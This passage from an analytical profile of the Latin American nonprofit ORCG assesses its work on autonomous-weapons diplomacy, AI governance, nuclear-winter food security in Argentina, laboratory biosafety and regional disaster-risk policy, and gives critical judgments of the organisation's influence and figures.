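ORCG's best example of regional leverage is arms control. In 1967, the Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America the first large, populated nuclear-weapon-free zone. The region's governments also worked together under the Biological Weapons Convention and, according to ORCG, helped bring about the convention's small support unit in 2006.

They tried something similar with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In February 2023 governments from Latin America and the Caribbean issued the Belén communiqué in Costa Rica, calling for negotiations on a legally binding international instrument to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. The Latin America report says every country in the region joined, but ORCG's theory of change correctly lists Nicaragua, Grenada and Dominica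 as exceptions. Late in 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by a large majority. Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico were among the sponsors.

Separate talks were under way in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to work out elements of an instrument by the convention's 2026 review conference, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The United States and Russia oppose a legally binding instrument.

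This supports a limited version of ORCG's claim. Latin American governments helped put a binding treaty on the agenda, but they had partners in other regions, and the discussions were already about a decade old when they met in Belén. They have not yet obtained the binding commitment they asked for. States that do not build a weapon can make the subject harder to ignore, but those that build it have far more say over what the rules contain. The same would probably be true of an agreement on frontier AI.

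The region has also found it harder to act together on AI in general than on weapons. Ministers issued declarations at AI ethics summits in Santiago (2023), Montevideo (2024) and Santo Domingo (2026). Yet *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds no regional framework for governing AI and considers binding regional agreements unlikely, because institutions are fragmented, money is short and countries depend on foreign technology firms. It considers training, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary for risks more promising. Capacity also differs greatly between countries. According to Latinoamérica21's *Brazil and AI diplomacy*, Brazil treats AI as a matter of foreign policy, while Colombia has yet to turn its roadmap into working capabilities and Bolivia has only begun to legislate. For now, the region's diplomatic tradition is more useful for joint campaigns on a single issue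 than for a common AI policy.

### ORCG's input to the United Nations

In 2023 ORCG also answered a call for papers from the office of the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology with *Operationalizing AI Global Governance Democratization*. ORCG lists the paper as non-public, but the title suggests an argument for giving more countries a say. That would match the Latin America report, in which ORCG urged governments to join international forums to "democratize international AI governance". In the same year ORCG wrote four notes with partner institutions, including the Simon Institute for Long-term Governance, which works on how international bodies handle catastrophic risks. ORCG's review of 2024 lists no further paper on AI for the UN.

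The organisation developed its case for multilateral rules in an article, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which it submitted to a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. To securitise an issue is to present it as a security threat, which can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The article examines how the United States does this with AI and distinguishes a threat-based approach, in which a government looks for an adversary and tries to stay ahead of it, from a risk-based approach, in which it accepts that it does not know exactly what could go wrong and tries to make many kinds of failure less likely.

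ORCG prefers the second, because a focus on threats encourages nationalistic competition, while many of the risks cross borders and need to be managed jointly. An accident with a powerful system could harm countries on both sides of a rivalry, and neither can prevent it just by being ahead. But some threats are real, and a government that expects a rival to use AI against it will not slow down just because a multilateral process would be better for everyone. It may also want proof that the rival is slowing down. ORCG accepts that states have national interests to balance against global security, but the balance depends mostly on the United States and China. Latin American countries still have good reason to favour multilateral rules, since they are unlikely to win a race to build the most capable models.

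The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand, thirty civil society and academic organisations contributed to Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a regional position. ORCG is not among the 18 organisations named as endorsing the final text, though it may have sent the UN its own comments.

Globethics and the other signatories begin with unequal access to AI. They ask for shared regional computing infrastructure and for a fund to preserve indigenous and creole languages in digital form, with developers of frontier models paying part of the cost. They want civil society to have a guaranteed place in decisions, including the power to request audits when risks are serious. On safety, they give priority to harms that already affect people, but promise not to neglect frontier models or AI agents that act with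 little human supervision. ORCG, by contrast, starts with rare events that could hurt people everywhere.

Some critics, following the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, think talk of catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI already harms. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* takes this criticism seriously but finds common ground in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence over the economy and the state little by little as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin Americans who worry about dependence on foreign technology already have a version of this concern. Gradual disempowerment fits ORCG's structural risks better than its scenarios of sudden disaster.

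The two sides have different priorities, but both want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and independent checks on AI developers. The signatories propose regional audit laboratories whose results other countries would recognise, with test data that represents the region's people and languages. The audits ORCG proposed in Spain were meant to look for dangerous abilities in AI models. One laboratory could do both kinds of test if it had the staff and computing power, and if developers in other countries gave it access to their models.

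## Preparing for food shortages, pandemics and other disasters

The work most closely tied to Torres Celis is *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (April 2023), a report that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) wrote with ALLFED as its first paid project. The journal version, *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, July 2024), credits him with part of the method, the analysis and the first draft, and with helping to manage the project.

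### How soot would cut harvests

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS) begins when a nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact throws particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles absorb and reflect sunlight, so the surface cools and less rain falls. Farming would suffer for several years, perhaps a decade, but the world's food stocks would last only months. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia had a mild version of this effect and led to a "year without a summer" in 1816.

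Researchers measure such an event by the weight of its soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The Argentine study uses 150 Tg, the worst case in simulations of nuclear war that the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published in 2022. Temperatures would fall by 7 to 15°C and rainfall by 20% to 70%. The world's calorie production from crops would drop by up to 90%, and about three-quarters of humanity could starve within two years. With 5 Tg, production would drop by about 7%, still the largest fall since the UN's food agency began keeping records.

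ORCG cites yearly probabilities of about 1% for a nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcano and 0.0001% for a giant asteroid. The 1% covers nuclear wars of any size, and a small one would produce far less soot than 150 Tg. The study is a plan for the worst case and does not include an estimate of how likely that case is.

Argentina and Uruguay would fare better than most countries because they lie in the temperate south, where the cooling would be weaker, and grow much more food than their people eat. In Xia's simulations, Argentina's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year rises by 7% with 16 Tg of soot, but falls by a third with 47 Tg and by 74% with 150 Tg.

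ORCG compared Spanish-speaking countries on political stability, government effectiveness, supply chains and ability to feed themselves in a nuclear winter. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile did best, and ORCG chose Argentina because it could produce the most food. The team then reviewed the literature and held 11 interviews with officials and experts. Four of the five international experts worked for ALLFED, which had co-produced the report, so the interviews provided little outside check on its ideas.

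### From famine to exports

The calorie estimates come from ALLFED's food model, which calculates how to use stored and newly grown food each month so that as few people as possible starve. It assumes that each person needs 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per day and that everyone gets an equal share of the food. The table gives the results from the journal paper, along with some multiples calculated from its figures.

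| Case | Kcal per person per day | Multiple of need |
|---|---|---|
| Today, all crops counted before any go to animals or fuel | 28,000 | 13 |
| Today, after feed and biofuel use | about 4,800 | 2.3 |
| 150 Tg, current use of crops continues | 1,500 | 0.7 |
| 150 Tg, people eat the feed and biofuel crops | about 7,800 | 3.7 |
| As above, plus moved crops, seaweed and industrial foods | over 8,000 | 4 or more |
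| As above, plus greenhouses and about twice the cropland | up to 14,000 | 6.7 |

Most of the extra food would come from people eating the maize and soya that Argentina grows in enormous amounts for livestock and fuel. Animals return only a small part of the calories they eat. If people ate those crops instead, the country would go from feeding 71% of its population to having more than three times the food it needs, even without building greenhouses. Xia's team found much the same with a different model. They estimated that if trade stopped and livestock farming continued, 1.2 million Argentines would starve in the second year, but none would if half of the animal feed went to people.

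The other measures matter mainly for exports and for a varied diet. Farmers would start moving crops at once, because the worst years come early. Cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes, wheat and northern varieties of maize would replace those that could no longer grow in their present areas. Simple greenhouses would expand from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years. Cropland would grow from 37 million to 72 million hectares over three years, mostly by converting pasture. ORCG also wanted the state to guarantee a minimum price by buying harvests in advance, so that farmers could afford to try unfamiliar crops.

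Seaweed is the least convincing item. Argentina harvested over 30,000 wet tonnes a year at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s but now produces almost none, and it lacks trained workers and enough rope. The 2023 report recommends reviving the industry for scenarios below 50 Tg, yet its model includes seaweed at 150 Tg. People can also digest only a limited amount of seaweed. Factories that make sugar from wood pulp and protein from methane would add only about 200 kcal per person per day, from month 15 to month 35, and in the model that food goes to animals.

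### How far to trust the figures

Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues say that an intensive response could save almost 300 million people from famine through exports, but that figure seems to include Argentines. Producing 14,000 kcal a day for each of Argentina's roughly 46 million people would feed about 307 million in all, about 260 million of them abroad.

The larger problem is supplies. Argentina used about 5 million tonnes of fertiliser in 2020 and made 2.3 million. ORCG proposed importing more, with nitrogen fertiliser coming from Brazil and the United States. But a war that produced 150 Tg of soot would probably involve the United States, which would be unlikely to be a dependable supplier afterwards. Doubling the cropland would need even more fertiliser, fuel and machinery when trade was most likely to break down. The separate estimate for expanding farmland also assumes that new fields yield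 as much as existing ones, although farmers generally use the best land first. ORCG acknowledges this and the uncertainty about trade.

Equal sharing may be the most optimistic assumption. Argentina is a federation whose provinces have their own constitutions and rules, and a province with surplus grain might keep it. Even the scenario in which the country carries on as before assumes that stored food is shared equally and that farmers slaughter enough animals to halve feed use.

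The estimates also fell between the 2023 report and the journal paper. With the full set of measures, the estimated food supply was five to seven times the country's needs in the report and four to six times in the paper. Without any measures, it went from barely enough food to a clear shortage. The conclusion about animal feed still holds by a wide margin, so Argentina could probably feed itself if its government acted quickly and kept order. The amount it could export is far less certain.

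### From the report to Argentina's disaster plan

The early audience was small, with 52 downloads. In the same forum replies, JorgeTorresC wrote that the team was waiting for comments from officials before arranging interviews with the Argentine press. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture later posted a summary of the report on its website, *Food security in Argentina in the event of an abrupt reduction*.

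In June 2023 Silvia La Ruffa, executive secretary of SINAGIR, Argentina's national risk management system, wrote a foreword to the report. She noted that the national disaster plan did not cover the loss of sunlight and invited ORCG to register for SINAGIR's council of civil society organisations. She also hoped that the recommendations would feed into the 2024–2030 plan, which nineteen technical commissions were drafting at the time. Technical Commission 7, which dealt with information and risk scenarios, included a chapter by ORCG on extreme food catastrophes in its working manual.

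The plan that Argentina adopted does not include the chapter. A new government took office in December 2023 and reorganised the state. SINAGIR's secretariat revised the draft to fit the new structure, merging subjects and keeping ten commissions. The national council saw the revised draft in August 2025, and the security minister approved it on 14 April 2026 through the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026).

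The new plan, República Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026), does not include nuclear winter or an abrupt loss of sunlight among its hazards, themes or objectives. Its ten themes include floods and storms, landslides, volcanoes, earthquakes, industrial accidents, fires and drought. The volcano chapter comes closest, since it lists ash that stays in the atmosphere among the indirect effects of an eruption. But its measures cover monitoring Argentine and Chilean volcanoes, warning aircraft and evacuating people, and it does not address several years of poor harvests. Commission 7's subject is now part of a wider theme that also includes communication and education. None of that theme's 17 specific objectives is about a food catastrophe.

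The government has not explained the omission. The change of administration is the most likely cause, since La Ruffa had encouraged the work and the new team cut the number of subjects. Alternatively, the commission may never have meant to move the chapter from its manual into the plan. Either way, ORCG influenced a working document but had no visible effect on national policy.

Drought is an example of how a hazard can get into such a plan. SINAGIR set up a drought commission in 2022, during the 2020–2023 dry period, and agencies that already monitored drought were ready to run it. No recent disaster has prompted similar planning for nuclear winter, and no Argentine agency measures it. There is still a limited opportunity to include it, because one objective calls for regular risk maps and scenarios and each commission is supposed to write yearly programmes. Funding would be another obstacle,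 since a 2024 decree abolished the emergency fund created by the 2016 disaster law, and provinces have to apply for prevention money project by project.

### Laboratories and new diseases

ORCG's work on biology covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Torres Celis was the lead poster of two studies, one of which mapped Latin America's high-containment laboratories and recommended ways to make them safer. Mapping is a sensible start because a government has to know about a laboratory to inspect it. The study covered laboratories at biosafety level 3, which handle germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and level 4, which handle the deadliest germs, for which there is often no vaccine or treatment. It also covered "3+" laboratories, a loose term for level 3 sites with extra protection.

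The other study proposed ways to prevent and detect emerging infectious diseases in Guatemala. These are diseases that are new to people or spreading to new places. ORCG also surveyed professionals in nine countries.

ORCG put its advice for the whole region in *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, which has five proposals on biology:

- connect disease surveillance across sectors and make it more transparent
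- strengthen the rules for high-containment laboratories
- hold exercises for outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose
- monitor resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs in livestock farming
- protect natural ecosystems

Work on surveillance, drug resistance and ecosystems is easy to defend to a health ministry because it also helps against ordinary disease. Laboratory rules and exercises are closer to ORCG's particular concern. Advances in biotechnology could let researchers or attackers make germs that spread more easily or kill more people, and ORCG warned that AI could help them do so. A hospital plan written for seasonal flu may be of little use against such a germ.

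Biological risks are also easier to get into official plans than nuclear winter. Argentina's 2025–2029 plan lists pandemics and epidemics among the hazards of every region and calls for response protocols from the health sector. This is not evidence of ORCG's influence, since COVID-19 was reason enough to include them. The plan's health objectives still omit high-containment laboratories, the part of the advice that most needed an advocate.

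### Risk management across Latin America

The rest of the Latin America report is about how governments handle risk in general. It covers Brazil and the region's Spanish-speaking countries, including Cuba and the Dominican Republic. The report examines which institutions are responsible for disasters, what national plans prioritize, how countries cooperate and whether public policy covers GCRs. It also draws on interviews with specialists, including some from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). It found that only a minority of countries had any strategy that dealt with GCRs, even indirectly, and these efforts were limited.

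ORCG gives several reasons why governments neglect such risks. Every country benefits when one of them prevents a global catastrophe, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Politicians have to fund preparation now and may be out of office before anything happens. People also tend to prepare for disasters they already know. Insurance programmes had failed to cover about 60% of past losses from natural catastrophes and 99% of those from outbreaks of infectious disease. ORCG cites an estimate that each dollar spent on prevention saves four to seven dollars in response, but that ratio comes from disasters in general and may not hold for a nuclear winter.

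It recommends that governments:

- include GCRs in national risk assessments
- reconsider how national registers rank risks
- improve the institutions that manage risk
- create ways to pay for this work
- cooperate more within the region and beyond it
- explain the risks clearly to the public

The second recommendation is the most useful because it addresses a flaw in how countries choose priorities. A register that ranks hazards by how often they have struck will put floods first and a nuclear winter last, however many people each could kill. The report also makes five proposals on ASRS, such as preparedness measures in national plans, regional cooperation and fair access to food in a crisis. *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina*, a separate ORCG and ALLFED policy brief on the subject by Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, makes recommendations for farming across the region.

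A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that much of the report was about ordinary disasters and that ORCG had not explained why it chose AI, biology and the loss of sunlight. The first point is accurate, since new funds, better institutions and clearer communication would also help with floods and earthquakes. That is partly an advantage, because a government that cannot coordinate ministries after a flood will not manage to ration food for years. But it leaves the report less room to discuss how a global catastrophe differs, above all that neighbouring countries may be unable to help.

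The second objection is only partly right. The report does justify its choice of these three risks, on the grounds that scientists and politicians have generally neglected them. This would explain why it leaves out climate change, which ORCG also counts as a GCR. But it does not show that the chosen risks are more likely or more harmful than the others, or that Latin America can do more about them. ORCG could have made a stronger case for ASRS, because the category groups nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts by their effect on the food supply. This suits countries that cannot prevent a war between nuclear powers but can prepare for the hunger after it.

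ORCG also worked with the regional bodies of UNDRR and the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. UNDRR's Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk, covers both rare and human-caused hazards, and a later review called for countries to identify new ones. This gave ORCG a good argument to take to governments, but the argument has limits. Argentina's new plan takes its four priorities from the framework and still leaves out the loss of sunlight.

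### An American law and the projects that needed money

In a March 2023 post, Torres Celis presented a United States law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, as a model for other countries. The law requires the federal government to assess these risks and write a strategy to manage them, and it makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible. Naming the responsible officials is probably the most useful feature to copy, because in Latin America there is often no single ministry in charge of these risks. The Argentine report lists ten government offices as most relevant, out of 110 reviewed.

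Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues later suggested similar legislation for Argentina, along with laws that would let the government quickly reduce the production required of the meat and biofuel industries in an emergency. These emergency powers follow more directly from their results, because redirecting crops prevents the famine. A law requiring an assessment would be easier to pass, but it would help prevent hunger only if officials acted on the findings.

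ORCG then looked for a model that several governments could use together. It planned to help Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply the OECD's framework on emerging critical risks, which are new or poorly understood dangers that could do great harm. All four countries belong to the OECD, so it would probably be easier to persuade them to apply its framework than to adopt a small non-profit's list of risks.

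Two other projects, on food security in Brazil and biosecurity in Mexico, would have extended earlier work. Brazil was a logical next step after Argentina because it is a major food exporter and the Argentine plan relied on continued trade with it. ORCG has not announced on the forum that the OECD, Brazilian or Mexican project went ahead, and ORCG warned in its 2025 emergency call that it might have to stop all work outside AI.
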